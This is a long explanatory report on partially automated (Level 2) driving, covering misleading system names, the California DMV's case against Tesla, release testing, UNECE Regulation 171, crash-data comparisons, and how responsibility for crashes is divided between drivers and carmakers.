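Every car in the survey was supposed to have both systems, so the survey could detect owners who underestimated their car but not the more dangerous mistake of believing that a car has a function it lacks. Owners who were correct and confident tended to mention having used the system, clear feedback from the car, or an explanation from the dealer. This doesn't prove that dealers' explanations work, since people who care about the technology may ask for them, but their effect is worth testing.

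Names also shape expectations. In 2019, IIHS told about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the others, including General Motors' Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving. Many people had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so the name itself may not explain the whole difference.

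In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), two groups learned about the same system under different invented names. One group's briefing called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. The other's called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's duties. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system and more willing to do other things while using it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing because both changed together, but carmakers choose both the name and how they describe the system.

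Training can improve a driver's first takeover. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compared a video, a simple virtual-reality tour, a more realistic one and no preparation. All three kinds of preparation improved trust and performance at first, but only the realistic tour improved the quality of the takeover. After three takeover requests, the groups performed about equally well, so drivers evidently learn quickly from practice when the car tells them to act. Silent failures are much rarer than takeover requests, and a driver's first one may kill somebody, so practising them in a simulator would be more valuable than adding more about them to the manual.

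### What Regulation 171 says about misleading terms

In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE says that carmakers should not market Level 2 systems with terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. It names no forbidden words and leaves that judgement to each country. The binding part is broader in that it prohibits carmakers from misleading consumers about what the system can do, its limits or its level of automation in documentation and educational materials, including websites and videos.

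The carmaker must also provide free information, in language a non-technical reader can understand, on topics such as the system's limits and how it changes modes. UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information. Nearly every driver learns the system's name, however, so a misleading name is hard to correct in a manual.

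### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought the best-known case about such names. According to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

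Tesla said the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the names. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the car and said "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

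The notices are a reasonable defence if the buyer reads them, but the argument about future updates implies that the name didn't describe the car on sale. In her decision, quoted by Daily Dot, the judge said a reasonable consumer would probably believe that the car could travel safely "without a human driver's constant, undivided attention". She called this belief wrong, and held that the DMV could act against deceptive advertising without showing that anyone had been deceived.

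She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or face the dealer suspension. Tesla had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

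Tesla complied but also sued. Engadget's *Tesla sues California DMV after it banned the term 'Autopilot'* reports that the company wants the ruling reversed. According to EVMagz, Tesla argues in its complaint that the DMV never proved that consumers had been misled into thinking the cars needed no supervision.

That kind of proof mattered more in a separate lawsuit by Tesla's customers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of evidence that the buyers had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court decided whether the buyers could sue together and did not clear the statement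 itself. A regulator can avoid this problem by judging the advertisement directly, before any driver has relied on it.

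## Testing whether drivers stay in control

A team can use a steering robot to test in a day whether the wheel yields to a force of 25 newtons. It takes much longer, and more than one kind of test, to find out whether people who have had the car for six months will still notice when it fails to detect a motorcycle. The team can stage dangerous failures only where nobody will get hurt, and people behave a little differently there than they do in everyday driving.

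| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How people respond when the car steers towards a motorcyclist without warning | Whether they would still be watching after months of uneventful driving |
| Test track | How the real steering, brakes and sensors behave, and how people respond to a dummy obstacle | How people behave in traffic, where nobody has made things safe for them |
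| Supervised road trial | Errors that nobody thought of staging, and how often they happen | How owners behave, because trained staff are at the wheel |
| Months of ordinary use | Whether drivers look away more as they come to trust the car | How they would respond to a dangerous failure, since few will meet one |
| Reports after sale | Rare failures and unexpected misuse | Most of the errors that drivers corrected in time |

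In a simulator, a silent failure surprises each participant only once, because afterward she watches for the next one. The team should therefore count only the first one. It should happen after the car has driven faultlessly for a long time, and the participant should get no more instruction than a buyer would. The team should record whether she hit the motorcycle, how many seconds she had to spare and where she had been looking. The track test repeats this in the real car with a soft dummy. In the Volvo experiment, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle, and no car with a result like that should go on sale as Level 2.

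Road trials need their own safeguards, because professional supervisors lose attention too. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car detected her 6 seconds before impact and determined that it had to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. But Uber had disabled emergency braking during automated driving and had not designed the system to alert the operator, who was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact.

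During a road trial, the team should log every correction the staff make. It can then replay each recording in a simulation without the correction to see whether the car would have hit something.

The team lends cars with cabin cameras to a cross-section of buyers for the months of ordinary use. Early results will probably make the car look better than it is. Mütze cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers already experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. The team should therefore compare each driver's glances with those from their own manual driving on similar roads, from the first week to the last, and call them after any sudden takeover to ask what they thought was happening.

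### What result should stop a release

The team has to combine results from different stages, because the safety of the car depends on both its errors and its drivers:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of those errors that drivers miss

Suppose the team will accept one crash of this kind per 10 million miles, and finds one dangerous error per 100,000 miles in the road trial. Drivers can then miss at most 1% of errors. To be 95% confident of that, the team would need to test 299 drivers and have them all correct the error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If engineers cut the errors to one per million miles, drivers could miss 10%, and 29 drivers would be enough. But drivers will probably watch better software less closely, so the team has to test people again with the new software.

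The limits below are illustrative.

| Measure | Stop the release if… |
|---|---|
| Collisions at the first silent failure (simulator and track) | Drivers may be missing more errors than the formula allows |
| Hazards the car misses (road trial) | It repeatedly misses one kind of hazard, and drivers can't correct that error in time |
| Glances away from the road (ordinary use) | Drivers make more glances of over 2 seconds than when driving by hand, or the number is still rising when the trial ends |
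| Drivers' own accounts (ordinary use) | More than one driver in 20 was wrong about who was steering |
| Injury crashes (after sale) | The driver had too little time to respond, in which case the maker disables the feature in every car until it has fixed the cause |

The team should write down its limits before the first test and give someone outside the project the power to enforce them, because after three years of work a team can explain away almost any bad result as an exception. Drivers' accounts should be sufficient grounds for stopping a release, but never for approving one that falls outside the limits, because in the Delft simulator study drivers who felt more in control did not react faster.

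### What Regulation 171 checks

UNECE combines an audit of the maker's documents, physical tests and monitoring after sale. The details here come from the original 2024 text.

In the audit, the maker must explain what the system does, what its limits are, how it behaves when a part fails and how drivers might misuse it. The approval authority simulates a fault in at least one component, but never in several at once. The maker must also supply evidence that its driver monitoring works, and the authority checks some critical situations itself, such as an object that is hard to detect. But the rules for the audit and the physical tests don't specify how many ordinary drivers should take part, or for how long.

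The authority runs the physical tests or watches the maker run them. In one test, the car follows a lead car that changes lanes three seconds before the lead car would hit a stationary vehicle. Nobody may correct the steering during these tests, so they show how the car behaves on its own but reveal little about whether a driver would intervene when needed.

The maker declares the highest speed at which its car can avoid each obstacle, and the authority tests that claim. A car with Ford's 65 mph limit for stationary vehicles could therefore pass in principle if the maker declared the limit and convinced the authority that driving above it was safe.

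A declared ability counts if the car succeeds in at least 90% of the relevant tests, according to the maker's evidence. The authority runs each basic test twice, then a third time if one run fails, and two successes are enough. If the car succeeds with probability *p* on each run, then:

chance of passing = *p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*)

A car that succeeds 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, but one that succeeds only 70% of the time still has a 78% chance. The authority's own runs are therefore a weak check on the 90% success rate, unless it uses its power to demand more runs. The authority must also vary the conditions, for example by using a different type of vehicle as the obstacle. A drive on public roads completes the physical tests but leaves out dangerous situations and failures.

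After sale, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that sets off an airbag or injures someone badly enough to need medical help, if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. Once a year it must also report figures such as the distance driven, the number of emergency stops for unresponsive drivers and how often the system switched itself off. It does not have to report how often drivers had to correct the car, although these corrections are the earliest sign of silent failures. The authority can agree on extra items with the maker, and should start with the number of driver corrections.

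Tesla's approval in the Netherlands involved more testing than this minimum. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, carried out more than 1,000 test runs and requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

### 250 million miles without a death

UNECE requires the system to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. Nobody can establish that from deaths before a car goes on sale. American roads have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a new system had exactly that rate, the chance of no deaths would be:

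chance of no deaths = e^(−rate × miles)

This chance falls to 5% when:

miles = −ln(0.05) ÷ rate = 3.0 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million

The system would have to cover 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average, and any death would raise that requirement. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated a figure of 275 million miles in 2016, using the slightly lower death rate of the time.

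| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Good systems would often fail this test. One with half the average death rate would have a 22% chance of completing the first 250 million miles without a death. A system 20% safer than average would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it, and its maker would have replaced the software many times by then.

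RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is 6% of the distance needed. At the average American death rate, the cars would have had an 84% chance of driving those 15 million miles without a death, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones.

Counting injuries instead of deaths would settle the question sooner, because injuries are roughly 60 times as common on American roads. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. The Dutch record is encouraging if RDW's "relevant incidents" include every injury, but RDW doesn't define the term. We also can't tell from a good record whether the car avoided the hazards itself or careful early customers corrected it, and the next 40,000 drivers may be less careful.

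### A sevenfold improvement from nothing

Tesla told Swedish regulators that cars using its system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. According to IT之家's *为拿FSD欧洲许可，特斯拉被指提交了夸大的安全数据* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, the comparison was flawed because Tesla counted only its own cars' crashes that set off an airbag, but all crashes, including minor scrapes, in other cars. Tesla also compared new Teslas with an American fleet whose average age is about 12 years, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指提交夸大FSD安全数据，误导欧洲监管机构* (2026).

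Mismatched crash comparisons can make automation look much safer than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the automation has no effect. New cars have five crashes per million miles, one of which sets off an airbag, and older cars have seven. Comparing the new cars' one airbag crash with all seven of the older cars' crashes makes the new cars look seven times as safe. The figure would rise further if the new cars were driven mostly on motorways, or if their drivers were more cautious than average or switched the system off in bad weather.

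Tesla also said in its presentation that the system could save 32,000 lives. IT之家 reports that this figure assumes Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times as safe as the vehicle it replaced.

RDW denies that Tesla gave it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). For its own assessment, RDW compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that didn't have it. This was a much better comparison because it removed the difference in the cars' ages. The drivers may still have differed, since those in the test cars were probably trained and the others were probably ordinary owners. A fairer trial would give the same owners access to the system in randomly chosen months and count all crashes in the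 months with and without access, whether or not the system was on.

### Design faults that only a crash exposed

Investigators can find a design fault from a single crash by reconstructing what the car detected, where the driver was looking and what the maker expected of both. The NTSB's investigation of the San Antonio crash, for example, showed that the driver relied on Ford's system to do more than its detection allowed.

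Calvert and colleagues found a similar gap in the Uber crash and in two Tesla crashes, one into a lorry in 2016 and the other into a parked police car in 2018. Official reports on the Uber and lorry crashes said that the automation had been working as designed, so both cars would have passed a test for broken parts.

The Delft team then applied the two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. The cars failed the tracking condition because none of them braked suitably for what was in front of it. They also failed the tracing condition, because the makers understood the cars' limits but used disclaimers to leave drivers responsible for stepping in, and drivers can't reliably watch a machine for long periods.

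The team concludes that this gap exists in partly automated cars generally, but it bases this on only three crashes, and for the one involving the police car it relied on press reports of what officers had said. The researchers accept that people driving by hand might also have crashed. Investigations start from failures, so they can explain how a design fails but can't show how often it does.

The Dutch Safety Board spent two years on *Who is in control?* (2019), which drew on several crash investigations. According to Mütze, it found that drivers overestimated, misunderstood and misused assisted driving systems, and that UN Regulation 79, which applied before Regulation 171, did too little to keep them attentive.

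A letter that ETSC sent to European ministers in June 2026 lists two open American federal investigations of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", one into cars that ran red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers when the cameras' view was impaired. The second directly concerns silent failures, since a driver who doesn't know that a camera's view is impaired has no reason to watch more closely.

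### Blacked-out crash reports

Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being on, including those that injure someone or require a vehicle to be towed. UNECE's window is only five seconds, so the US rule covers more crashes in which the driver took over too late or the system switched off.

The public learns little from most of these reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of them, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and has blacked out the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports. Tesla also hides the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, calling all three confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions, so competition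 doesn't seem to require it. Lambert notes that Teslas probably cover more miles with assistance on than any other make, so the company's large share of crashes doesn't prove that its cars are more dangerous. The same caution applies to the record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, that Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month*.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, in which Teslas had stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's filings confirm that driver assistance was on, but the rest is redacted. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, which would call for better detection, or stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, which would call for a safer place to stop.

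Journalists identify such crashes by matching the time, town and model in the filings to local news reports. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more found this way in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

### Who would investigate in Europe

ETSC (2026) points out that the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB, so it is unclear who would lead a technical investigation if a Tesla crashed in one of the countries that have accepted the Dutch approval, or whether other countries would hear about it. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for those countries. RDW replied that if something happened, it would contact the country's authorities to discuss it.

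Regulation 171 partly fills the gap, because an authority must inform all the others when a crash leads to a remedy. This excludes unexplained crashes, although several countries might each have one and see the pattern only by comparing them. ETSC wants investigators to treat such crashes more like aviation incidents, since a fault in one software version is present in every car that runs it. Until the EU has a body that can do this, each country could decide who will investigate crashes before it accepts an approval, and make access to the car's data a condition of acceptance.

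## Weighing safety against the driver's responsibility

Once investigators know what the car and the driver did, somebody has to answer for the harm. With a Level 2 car that is usually the driver, although better software gives her less reason to watch the road. The conflict can be set out as an argument:

1. Drivers feel responsible when they see danger and have to act.
2. A safer car shows them less danger and gives them less to do.
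3. So a safer car makes them feel less responsible.
4. The law still holds them responsible for what the car does.
5. So improving the car erodes the responsibility that the law assigns to them.

### Testing each step

The first step comes close to Suryana's proposition that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Suryana offers it for debate, as Dutch doctoral candidates do with their propositions. Its weak point is the word "only", because a lifeguard at a quiet pool can feel responsible all afternoon without seeing anyone in trouble. If "potentially hazardous" just means she knows that somebody could drown, the proposition is plausible, but then a driver could also feel responsible on an empty road because she knows what her car might miss. Several people in Nissan's stationary car would sooner trust the automation with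 their own safety than with their families', although the danger on the road would be the same, which suggests another source of responsibility.

The second step is true of automated steering but not of safety technology in general. Emergency braking, for example, prevents crashes but leaves the driver as busy as before.

The third step follows from the first two, but it matters less than it seems because feeling responsible doesn't make a driver able to act. In Volvo's test-track experiment, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, even though they had been told about their duties. In the Delft simulator, drivers who felt more in control did not react faster.

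The fourth step is broadly right, but a court asks whether the driver took as much care as a competent person would, and the answer doesn't depend on feelings. The philosophical idea behind this is answerability, which Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, trace to the thirteenth century. On this traditional view, a person answers to some authority for her actions because of the people they affected. Responsibility comes in degrees because people meet its conditions, knowledge and control, to different degrees. Coeckelbergh and Loh think the traditional view is too narrow for an age of automation, but the point about degrees is useful either way.

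A better car therefore leaves the driver just as legally responsible but less able to prevent the remaining crashes, so it is less fair to hold her responsible for all of them. The invented figures below show how this can happen while the roads get safer.

| | Ordinary software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per 10 million miles | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors that drivers miss | 10% | 50% |
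| Crashes per 10 million miles | 10 | 5 |

The better software halves the number of crashes, so it would be unreasonable to withhold it. But only half of drivers using it would have caught the error, compared with nine in ten using the ordinary software. Missing the error looks careless with the ordinary software, but it is hard to call a driver negligent for missing it with the better one.

### Whether to make the driver's job harder on purpose

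If drivers need to perceive hazards, creating real danger is the worst way to provide them. A car that errs ten times as often is safer only if drivers miss less than a tenth of the share of errors they missed before. In the table, going back to the ordinary software would be safer only if drivers then missed fewer than 5% of its errors, but they miss 10%. In some of the extra errors, the car would also hit motorcyclists, who never agreed to be put at risk to train the driver.

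Staged failures meant to keep drivers alert belong in a simulator. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage so that staff don't get used to finding nothing, but a mistaken find there leads only to a bag search and a few minutes' delay. A fake motorcycle shown on a windscreen could make the driver swerve and hit a real one, and after a few fakes she might ignore real motorcycles.

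Designers can, however, have the car show real dangers. If the display shows that low sun is weakening a camera, the driver has a good reason to watch more closely. Designers can also leave her some of the driving, such as sharing the steering or confirming a lane change with a glance. These tasks should direct her eyes to the road, which rules out quizzes and games. Nobody has shown that such tasks keep people alert for hours, so a team would have to test them over months and keep only those that help drivers catch errors.

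### Whom people blame when driver and car both fail

Awad et al. (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to swerve and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

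| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The difference went in the same direction every time, but it was only 2.6 points in the national sample, which is the best guide to public opinion. More interestingly, participants in the first study gave a machine main driver 68 points of blame when its backup was also a machine, but 57 when its backup was a person. The machine behaved identically in both cases, so having a human present reduced the blame it received.

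Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers and that national regulation may have to set the standard. They note that before the 1960s American carmakers were largely free from liability for injuries to people in their cars, because courts blamed crashes on bad driving. Regulators then had to introduce the idea that a car should protect its occupants in a crash. The opposite danger is that some people may stop correcting the car's interventions if they learn that the car is blamed for them.

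In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether the driver could have prevented the crash, a question these studies left out. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed attention checks. Each read about "Robyn", whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time before it suddenly signalled her to take over. She failed to and crashed. In one version she had been paying attention, and in the others she had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

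Participants understood that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held her mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers on a 100-point scale, and its maker's was about 56 points below. Participants did not shift blame to the maker when she was less able to act, and it made no difference whether she had chosen to read or her mind had wandered.

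Beckers and colleagues regard this as unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed ability. Their argument is persuasive when the driver's mind wanders, which happens to everyone and which automation encourages. It is weaker when the driver is reading the news, because she gave up her ability by choice, much as a drunk driver does. Many participants reasoned this way, writing that she had chosen to use the automation and should have known what it required. Most had little or no experience of partial automation (137 had never driven with it), so they may not have known how hard it is to supervise. In a follow-up study, researchers could tell half the participants about the research on vigilance and see whether this changes their answers.

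### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people who operate automated systems can protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car protects its passengers by crumpling in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having only limited control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in one critical tank, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and the control room's displays were misleading.

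Her second example shows how official rules can create the crumple zone. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew misunderstood the situation, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. For certification, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers how pilot and autopilot work together, so a failure of that cooperation can only be attributed to the pilot. Regulation 171's physical tests have a similar gap because they leave out the driver.

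Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, but within days the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

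Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed its software. Elish explains that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and that inquiries had already identified the cause before the story became public. A Level 2 driver also gets no warning of a silent failure, but she can see the road, so people assume that she could have noticed the problem.

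The concept is most useful as a warning to check who controlled what before assigning blame. It can't settle a particular case, because operators sometimes deserve much of the blame, as the driver near Seattle did when he chose to look at his phone. Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea and wrote about public perception rather than legal liability, so her cases can't show how often courts assign blame wrongly.

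### A full press on the accelerator

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows the danger of a car that always lets its driver override it. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 with "Full Self-Driving" engaged was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, approaching a junction where the street ended and traffic had to turn right. The driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, with over five times the energy it would have had at the speed limit. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside her home.

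The driver told police that he had passed out. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that he showed no signs of intoxication and that Avila's family is suing him and Tesla for negligence. Tesla's head of AI software said that the accelerator was still down after the impact, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

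The NTSB's findings are preliminary and leave the probable cause open, although The Next Web writes that the agency blamed the driver and cleared the software. The pedal data show how the driver pressed the pedal but not why he did. An impatient driver or an unconscious one could press it to the floor, and a car that treats every press as deliberate can't distinguish between them.

Drivers should still be able to override the car easily to steer around a motorcyclist it has failed to detect, because the driver may be the only one who has seen the danger. But there is hardly ever a good reason to floor the accelerator towards a house. Regulation 157 already lets a Level 3 car weaken or block an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. A Level 2 car could apply the same exception to the accelerator alone and leave the brake and steering wheel to the driver. If the car wrongly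 detected an obstacle, the driver would lose some acceleration, which is rarely dangerous but could be when she is pulling out of another vehicle's path. The team would have to measure how often that happens before relying on the exception.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

| Position | Who answers for a crash | Best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the driver answerable, and design for it | The driver, plus the maker if the design let her down | Only she can correct a silent failure | People can't supervise reliably for long |
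| Move liability to the maker while the car drives | The maker | Whoever can fix the car pays for its errors | The car must manage without a supervisor |
| Remove the driver | The maker or the operator of the service | Nobody has to supervise, or can override by mistake | Nobody on board can correct the software |

### Keeping the driver answerable

There are reasons to hold the driver responsible. She is present, she chose to switch the system on, and the threat of punishment may make her more careful. One of the Tesla owners in Nordhoff's interviews kept both hands on the wheel mostly because of that threat. Holding the driver responsible also tells a victim's family whom to hold to account, whereas nobody may be held to account if blame is spread over hundreds of engineers.

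But punishment can only influence a driver's choices, not remove the limits of human attention. It may persuade her to put her phone away, but it can't make her notice a rare error after months without one. Holding her responsible is therefore fair only if the carmaker has given her the time, information and controls she needs, and has tested whether ordinary drivers can use them. If it hasn't, it should bear part of the blame. An American jury has already divided blame between a driver and a carmaker in this way.

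In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

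McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, CBT News reports. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not done enough to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee alone and said that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. It argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops.

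In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the total harm at about $129 million.

- Tesla's share of the compensation: 33% × $129 million = about $42.6 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla only: $200 million
- Total for Tesla: about $243 million

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked the court in July to throw out the verdict, objecting to a legal duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. WLF, a legal foundation that also supports Tesla, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three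 times the compensation. The $200 million is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but 1.6 times the total, so whether it exceeds the cap may depend on which figure the court uses.

The Chamber's objection has some merit, since a carmaker can't know in advance every feature a jury will think it should have fitted. But if the industry standard were always a defence, no carmaker would have a legal reason to improve on it. Better driver monitoring was available to Tesla, and General Motors was already using a camera in 2019 to check where drivers were looking.

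Dividing the fault also affects what makers build. Suppose a car can expect to cause $1,000 of crash costs over its life, and that a better driver monitor would halve this for $200. (The figures are invented.)

- If the maker pays none of the costs, it saves nothing by fitting the monitor
- If it pays 33%, it saves $165, less than the monitor costs
- If it pays all of them, it saves $500

The monitor is worth fitting for society as a whole, but a maker interested only in money wouldn't fit one unless it bore at least 40% of the costs. Punitive damages can make up the difference, though unpredictably. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla has settled or won most similar cases, so one jury's decision can't show whether Awad and colleagues were right to fear that juries favour carmakers.

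### Moving liability to the maker

Great Britain divides responsibility more cleanly. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road, ready to step in. A company, normally the car's maker or developer, must answer to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no driving offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously while driving itself. She is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

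This follows advice from the official law commissions, and Beckers and colleagues cite it as a sign that regulators see the unfairness of punishing users. An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the insurer pay victims first and lets it reclaim the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker, so a victim doesn't have to wait six years for a jury to examine the software. Managers can also face prosecution if their company gives the regulator false or incomplete safety information, so responsibility can be traced to a specific person. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

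The Act protects a user only after her car has passed a demanding test. A Level 2 car can't pass because, by definition, a driver has to supervise it, so the driver near Seattle would have been just as liable in Britain. The user-in-charge must also respond to a takeover request. When the time allowed runs out, she becomes responsible for the driving again, whether or not she is ready. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took nearly 26 seconds to resume control, so regulators will have to account for slow drivers when they set this period.

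If authorisation is expensive, a maker could avoid the liability by selling an extremely capable Level 2 car instead, as Mercedes did when it replaced Drive Pilot. Drivers would then be fully responsible for a car that seemed to drive itself. The Act partly guards against this by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could lead people to think it can drive itself. Lawmakers could go further and make the maker liable for a fixed share of the harm whenever a Level 2 car makes an error that most tested drivers fail to correct. This would give the maker a reason to run the test without removing the driver's reason to watch.

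### Removing the driver

Elish recounts that Google's self-driving car programme, now Waymo, gave up on cars that hand control to a person in the hardest moments, because it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. Its taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the first 56.7 million of these driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

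This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for Level 2, although it comes from Waymo itself. Serious injuries are rare, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Showing that a system is less deadly than the average driver would take 250 million miles without a death, and the mileage here is less than a quarter of that. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, maintains them and has staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. A private car that has to work on any road in any weather would have none of these advantages.

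Other companies' results may be very different. The Next Web reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have crashed at roughly four times the average rate for human drivers. The comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because companies have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers often don't. But it shows why nobody can infer the safety of one driverless car from another's record. The philosophical article *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that driverless cars will crash less than average drivers, and accepts that if they don't, its question about who should be responsible for their crashes is moot.

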